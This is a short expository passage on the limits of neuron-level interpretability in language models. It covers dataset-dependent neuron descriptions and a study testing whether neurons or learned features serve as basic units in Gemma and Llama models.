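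Even an accurate description of a neuron may not cover new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. Researchers usually describe a neuron from its activations on a particular collection of text. A mode that appears only in other kinds of text would be missing from the description, and ablating it would not increase the loss on the original collection.

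It is also still unclear whether neurons are the best units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit should accurately explain the model's internal activity and keep a clear meaning across different texts. In tests on Gemma and Llama models, neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements.
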